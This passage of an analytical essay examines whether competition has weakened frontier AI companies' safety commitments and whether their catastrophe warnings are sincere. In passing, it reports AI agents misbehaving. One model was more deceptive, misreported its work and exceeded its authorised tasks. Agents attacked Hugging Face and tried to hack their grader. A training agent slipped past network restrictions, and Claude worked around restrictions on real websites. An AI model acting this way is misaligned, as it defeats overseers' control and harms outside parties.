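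OpenAI has also committed to spending around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. It can pay for that only if sales keep growing quickly, so postponing a major model is expensive. But it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter, enough to cover operating losses of that size for almost three years. Losses also can't fully explain the weaker safety promises, because Anthropic loses far less and has weakened its promises too.

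### Shorter tests and late reports

Developers usually release a model with a system card or model card, which describes the model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. In 2025 several of these cards came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

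When a card is late, people are using the model before outsiders can read the test results, though the company may still have run its tests. More direct evidence about testing came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient, which is plausible, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But one tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing, and automated tests are not much help in finding a problem that nobody has thought to test for.

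### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in the same month. The company can now relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is vaguer, and says that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

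Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that all of the company's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, although the condition was in a footnote.

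There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a rival already sells a model that will help anyone build a weapon, a second company's refusal to help protects few people and may drive customers away. But when several companies have similar clauses, one careless developer can give all the others a reason to lower their standards. Each company also decides for itself whether its rivals' safeguards are comparable.

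### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would have matching safeguards in place before going further. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to its early models, and ASL-3 to models that could help people with limited expertise make chemical or biological weapons.

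Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy. In October 2024 it admitted some lapses, including a round of tests that ran three days past the three-month limit. The new version of the policy extended the limit to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

The change of 14 May 2025 was more significant, although Anthropic logged it as minor. Until then, the only insiders the ASL-3 security standard did not cover were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable staff working for a foreign government. The amended footnote widened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. Eight days later Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the launch of Claude Opus 4. The timing suggests that the company adjusted the standard to what it could deliver by the launch, though it may also have concluded that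 the original was unrealistic. The wider exclusion matters because Klaus Fuchs, the Manhattan Project spy, was this sort of insider.

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that language. It lists what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, and separately lists what the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights is now only on the industry list.

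Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason for dropping the promise to pause. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet the policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would become too great a disadvantage.

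Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one. In biology, its main example, models passed most of the quick tests, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the trials finished. Governments had also done less than the company expected.

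The rewrite raised one of these unclear thresholds considerably. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that misalignment risks were under control. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 changed the threshold to AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not use the change to avoid writing one.

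Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He grants that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic abandoned many of its earlier commitments.

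Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards. The new policy instead requires regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally. Anthropic will also try to match a competitor's safeguards when they work better and cost about the same. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

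Anthropic's own account contains a better argument against the change. Anthropic says the old policy pushed staff to build better filters for weapons-related content, because they couldn't launch certain models without them. The replacement for the later safety levels is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but not binding. Anthropic hopes publishing the goals will push staff in the same way, but missing one doesn't stop a launch.

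Later amendments strengthened outside oversight of Anthropic's Risk Reports but loosened the requirement for staff access to them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance be able to read the unredacted reports, and now requires access for only 200 employees or more.

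### Months before anyone was told

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip did little damage because the police treated it as spam. But according to Fortune, the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

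A delay like this could mean that a company kept quiet about something it knew, or that it hadn't noticed. Neither would have brought a product out sooner, so these cases are weaker evidence of racing than the shortened tests are. But if the companies hadn't noticed, they were running agents faster than they could check what the agents had done, as OpenAI apparently was when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

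OpenAI was quicker after an incident on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to be offline during training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI disclosed the incident five days after it happened. It also halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added precautions. This is one of the few known cases of a company stopping development as well as a release.

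### Releases and tests that companies held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, on 28 September, in what appears to be its most expensive act of restraint. In internal tests, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

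The flaw seems to have come with an improvement. Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up on a hard task, and an agent that persists through obstacles may also exceed limits its user has set. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says OpenAI was still looking for the right balance and planned to keep refining the underlying model.

Shelving Astra shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch date even under financial pressure. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would protect strangers when doing so hurts its customers, because customers themselves don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "critical" for cybersecurity on 3 September, meaning that with the right tools the model could find new weaknesses and attack well-defended systems by itself. OpenAI was therefore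 willing to release a model with a very dangerous ability, but held one back because it didn't reliably obey. It also kept releasing other models, including the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models is a better test, because the danger was mainly to outsiders. In early April 2026 it gave the first of them, Mythos Preview, only to a small group of trusted organisations. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks on them, and delaying wider release gave those organisations time to fix them. Anthropic gave up some sales, at least for a while. The restriction did not stop it from building stronger models.

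The government was partly responsible for the later limits. On 12 June, Washington barred Anthropic from offering Mythos to foreigners on national security grounds, then lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to trusted partners first, but did so at the government's request, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. Neither case is good evidence of what a company would do without government intervention.

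In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. The suspension protects outsiders, but tests on a simulated internet are less realistic and take work to build. The suspension also came after the incidents, and a more cautious company might have started with a simulated internet.

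### How outside experts grade the companies

Individual cases can mislead, since anyone can pick the ones that suit their argument. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* tries to be more systematic. Its publisher is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators and sent a survey to each of nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The overall score is the average of the six grades, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

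| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The industry's weakest area was "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Small differences in letter grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 for a C+.

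Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally near certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. His description is harsher than Anthropic's policy, under which the company promises to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. But Russell has a point, because a company following that policy could release a model it considered dangerous if it thought the benefits were large enough.

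The grades have serious limits, most of which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. The graders can't verify what companies claim, or easily tell a careless company from a secretive one. They have almost no evidence on how well companies protect their model weights. Only five companies answered the survey, and the index counts answering it as an indicator of good conduct. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that position and still test its models well. Mistral, which publishes its weights, objects that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models.

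### Who kept the Seoul promises?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve that have done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Six others had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

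The METR list is undated, so some of the six may have published frameworks since. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no full framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

Twelve of the twenty companies kept the easiest promise. The companies also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. That promise makes no exception for careless rivals, so it is hard to reconcile with frameworks that do, or with Anthropic's statement that it cannot follow its own industry recommendations unilaterally. Nobody has published a reliable count of the companies that have kept this harder promise, and producing one would be difficult because each company sets its own thresholds and can move them.

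### What happened when nuclear reactors faced competition

The deregulation of American nuclear power was close to an experiment in how competition affects safety. For the industry's first four decades, regulated utilities ran the reactors, and most owned only one or two. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) describes how, from the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. Others expected better management, because an owner would work hard to avoid an expensive shutdown.

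Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested these predictions using difference-in-differences, which here meant comparing the change at sold reactors with the change at reactors that utilities had kept. The whole industry was changing, so a before-and-after comparison of the sold reactors alone would have been misleading. Suppose incidents fell from ten a year to six in the sold group and from ten to eight in the other. The method would attribute only two of the four avoided incidents to the sale. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. This is fairly plausible here, since the sales depended heavily on state electricity laws and less on each plant's safety.

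Hausman measured safety using federal records, including those on unplanned events that disrupt a reactor, fires, serious rule violations and workers' exposure to radiation. After the sales, safety improved and the reactors produced more electricity. Davis and Wolfram estimated that operating efficiency rose by about 10%, mostly because outages were fewer and shorter.

The likely explanation is that profit and everyday safety went together. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs through state-approved prices. An independent owner earned nothing from a reactor that was off, so it had good reason to fix the kinds of fault that cause both accidents and shutdowns. Many buyers also owned several reactors and could apply lessons from one to another, so better management may explain as much of the improvement as competition does.

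This is good evidence that competition doesn't always make a dangerous industry less careful. It supports limited optimism about AI, because a company that sells agents to businesses also loses money when its product fails. OpenAI's decision about Astra fits that pattern.

But the reactor owners were running old plants of known design, not racing to build something new. They all sold the same product, so a rival that ran its reactor recklessly couldn't take the whole market. Federal inspectors worked at every site, and their agency could order a plant to close. The federal government did restrict an AI release in June 2026, but it had to use export controls, and it has no comparable inspectors inside AI companies.

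Hausman's measures also capture frequent, fairly minor problems. None of the reactors melted down, so the data can't directly show whether the sales changed the chance of a meltdown. This problem is worse for AI, because the feared disaster has never happened and nobody is sure which minor incidents predict it. Even for reactors, the result may not last. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) warned that the plants were ageing and some might struggle to stay profitable.

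### No company without competitors

Hausman could compare reactors that were sold with reactors that weren't. AI has no equivalent comparison group, because all frontier developers have faced pressure from rivals for years, and at the same time. Comparing companies with each other doesn't isolate the effect of competition either. Anthropic scores higher than xAI, but both have competitors, and they differ in their founders, staff and customers.

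Comparing a company with its earlier self gives slightly better evidence. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when it had a comfortable lead, and reportedly allowed only days for some models in 2025, when several rivals were close behind. This fits the race models. But over the same two years OpenAI also automated many of its tests, began releasing models more often and lost several of its leading safety researchers. Any of these changes could have shortened testing without pressure from rivals. A stronger study would check whether testing times shrink just after a competitor's launch, but researchers would need internal schedules that companies don't publish.

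The companies' own explanations have the same weakness. Anthropic cites competition as a reason for dropping its pause commitment, which is the most direct statement available that a rival's speed changed a safety policy. The explanation is also convenient, because it makes the decision look forced. Some of Anthropic's other reasons would apply even to a company with no rivals. Its tests would still be ambiguous, and it cites a study by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" for anyone. A monopolist could have waited for better tests and security without being overtaken, but its investors would still have wanted a return. No such company exists, so we can't tell whether it would have waited.

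## Do companies warn of catastrophe out of concern or self-interest?

A company's explanation or warning can serve its interests and still be true. Critics have accused AI companies of frightening people for profit since at least February 2019. That month, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in case people misused it, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic faced the same suspicion over a much bigger claim when he asked the whole industry to slow down.

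### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gives two reasons for the request in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he fears it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He describes OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the software grading their work. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he wants every frontier developer to act as if its own systems had carried out the attack.

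His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to its models and processes. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way.
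3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He calls this pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting it.

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to work on, and he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

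That is a decent answer about laboratory research but a weaker one about government, because legislators could have spent those three years setting up a regulator. The change of mind also looks convenient, since Anthropic now leads the race and Amodei promises in his essay that developers will get time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023, so if it were purely self-interested, it should have liked the idea of a halt at GPT-4's level, which would have let it catch up. Elon Musk did sign the letter, in the same month that he incorporated xAI.

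### How rivals and staff responded

Sam Altman agreed within hours. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, and pointed to his July proposal for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight.

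Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) notes that the four AI chiefs had not proposed the same thing. Amodei wanted the watchdog inside the company, Hassabis wanted it outside, and Musk said Amodei was right without specifying about what. Endorsing a slowdown commits them to little when each can mean something different by it.

A few days before the essay came out, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published a series of posts accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first (Outlook Business, *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*).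 *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Musk called the resignation staged, days before he endorsed Amodei's essay.

### Self-regulation, cartels and capture

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but doesn't find this very reassuring. He thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise any of them once they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators whom Anthropic invites and pays would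 depend on the company, and that if they earned a fifth as much as its engineers, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less well supported. The September essay calls regulation of every American frontier company the most effective method, because it also covers companies that won't cooperate.

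That passage appears in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which argues that government involvement makes matters worse. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to hold back so that they all earn more. AI companies spend enormous sums to avoid being overtaken, and an agreed slowdown would let them spend less without falling behind. The magazine compares the plan to the 1930s, when the president of General Electric promoted government-backed trade associations that would keep prices high. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, which Amodei suggested, says it takes no money from AI companies. But the magazine reports that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for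 $1 billion over five years.

The cartel theory fits OpenAI, which has huge losses, better than Anthropic, which Karpf says had made a profit for two quarters in a row by the time of the essay. The magazine's best point is that rules pushing models such as GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, off the market would have left Hugging Face, the victim, with fewer tools. Hugging Face used GLM to work out what the agents had done after the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked its questions.

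The essay's request for a "narrow waiver" to let companies hold certain safety conversations led to a dispute over antitrust law. When AI companies took the idea to Congress and federal regulators, they asked for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and want to structure safety talks differently until Washington has better leadership. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But a company that wanted a slowdown and didn't expect Congress to impose one would also ask for both. The companies' shift from a narrow request to a broad one is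 a better reason for suspicion.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the industry they are supposed to govern. He argues that small companies, unlike large ones, can't absorb the fixed costs of compliance, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article. Amodei's answer is to apply the law only to frontier developers, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* explains. This protects a start-up that adapts small models for businesses, but it does less for a challenger about to reach the frontier, which would become subject to the rules just as it became a threat to Anthropic.

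For *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the Associated Press asked former insiders what the companies stood to gain. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), points out that the companies wanted to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators, and weren't asking for more oversight from CAISI. Stosz now works at an organisation that evaluates models, so he has an interest in who gets that work, but he also knows the field. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the companies are using safety to justify barriers against competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, fears that all the talk uses up the political will to act.

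### What each explanation predicts

These critics disagree about whether the companies believe their own warnings. The three main possibilities are that the warnings are sincere, strategic, or both. Answering "both" can be a way to avoid deciding, because it fits almost any behaviour unless someone specifies what would contradict it.

| Evidence | Sincere | Strategic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the warnings began | Before there was money in them | When investors or lawmakers started paying attention | Early, but louder when useful |
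| What people with nothing to gain think | The danger is real | The danger is mostly marketing | The danger is real, but the companies' remedies are suspect |
| Which rules the companies support | Strict ones, even at their own expense | Ones that hurt rivals more | Real ones, until their own position is at risk |

### Warnings without a product to sell

The fear is much older than the companies. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei traces his own work on the risks to 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. The paper he links to, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, shows an early interest in misalignment, but it contains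 little about catastrophe and is mostly about modest accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase.

This history makes it hard to argue that the companies invented the danger to sell chatbots, but they may still have used it to their advantage. Altman's fear of superintelligence helped OpenAI recruit researchers and donors, and even if he believed the danger was real in 2015, warning about it could still be profitable in 2026.

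Warnings are more persuasive from people who have given up money. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, though the company later let him keep his shares. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

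Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues believe. He is less useful on corner-cutting, since he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that pressure would lead it to do so later. Kokotajlo, who runs an advocacy group, also advised him before he resigned. A resignation proves only that someone is sincere. Companies that advertise their concern about extinction attract people who already share it, so agreement among their staff is not independent confirmation of the risk. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO on slowing* (2026). Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could either protect or damage.

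The sceptics have financial interests too. Jensen Huang, who says alarm about AI is excessive, runs the company that sells most AI chips. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he has a financial stake in Anthropic has to discount the sceptics' views for the same reason.

### How the companies have lobbied

Lobbying shows what companies do when a rule might bind them. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before a disaster had happened. After legislators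 made many of these changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. Musk and more than 100 employees of the leading AI companies supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

A milder successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had instead asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. But a company can support a law without following its spirit. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will give the state one version and actually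 use another.

OpenAI's record in Europe is the clearest case of a company saying one thing in public and another in private. In 2022 it told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk, according to documents that Time magazine obtained. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for advanced AI. About a week later he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within fifteen days of his Senate testimony, he had withdrawn the threat and signed the statement on extinction. OpenAI did sign the voluntary code that accompanies the Act in 2025, as did Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused.

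Campaign money also divides the companies. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, wants one national framework instead of state AI laws. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. On 30 November, Brockman and Altman published a memo arguing for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Someone who wants federal rules instead of state ones can support both Leading the Future and such limits, but until Congress acts, the practical effect of opposing state laws is to leave AI without rules.

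OpenAI's lobbying therefore fits the strategic explanation fairly well up to 2025, while Anthropic's fits a mix of concern and self-interest. Anthropic has supported real laws, but ones that it had helped to soften or could easily meet. Its latest requests are harder to explain as regulatory capture. In Part 2, Amodei asks Congress to let regulators block a dangerous model's training as well as its release, with an agency such as CAISI setting the danger thresholds, which largely answers Stosz's complaint. He also wants to let states go further than federal law and to keep companies liable for harm even when they have complied with federal law. A company seeking cheap, predictable rules would oppose both. But these are only requests so far, and nobody knows yet whether Anthropic's lobbyists will defend them once a bill exists.

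### What the slowdown has cost

Anthropic announced on the same day that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how anyone outside would know, since Anthropic alone has seen the original schedule and decides when the work is good enough to continue. Anthropic had also already disclosed part of this to investors in October, in a filing before its share offering that listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to the business.

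The filing makes the delay more credible, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. But six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic still released the products it is selling this autumn. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the day of the announcement. That doesn't prove that investors reward caution, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

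Earlier, in June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide suspension of frontier AI development, provided that no competitor used it to get ahead, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. Few people expected every competitor to agree, so a company could have made this offer without sacrificing anything, whether it was sincere or cynical.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

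Critics also say that warnings about future AI help companies avoid blame for present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, and that armies already use AI systems to kill people. A *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint in 2023. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies by asking why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks.

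Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the technology's immediate harms. For a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, recording their predictions and methods in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, then rated how much various risks worried them. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were already more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

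The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed supply of worry. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, and no one has run such an experiment on a parliament. A legislature has limited time, and money that a foundation spends on rogue AI work can't also fund work on surveillance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction between readers and institutions. It discusses the experiments alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

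Present and future harms have also become harder to separate since 2023. The Associated Press lists uncontrolled hacking among the subjects that companies would rather avoid, but Amodei built his essay around a hacking incident, though one involving a rival company. The charge of avoidance fits data centres, surveillance and military use better, because the essay's case for pacing barely depends on them.

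### Whether to believe a warning, and whom to trust with the rules

In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits on the chemicals, which were destroying the ozone layer. It was also developing substitutes that it could sell for more. Its motives were mixed at best, but the ozone layer was thinning. British scientists in Antarctica, who had no commercial stake in CFCs, had published the evidence a year earlier.

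A speaker's motive can't make a claim true or false, but it affects how much listeners should learn from hearing it. What matters is how much likelier the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger is real) / P(warning if it isn't)

Suppose someone thinks a new AI system has a 10% chance of being seriously dangerous. A company that profits from sounding powerful might issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Its warning should raise the estimate only to about 14%. An employee who loses money by speaking up might do so 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% if it weren't, which would raise the estimate to 40%. These figures are invented, but they show why Coxon's posts deserve more weight than Altman's. Even a self-interested warning shouldn't make anyone less worried,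 as long as the company is somewhat more likely to give it when the danger is real.

The best evidence about the danger doesn't depend on whether executives are telling the truth. Hugging Face detected the July attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, and the British government ran its own tests of what models can do to a network.

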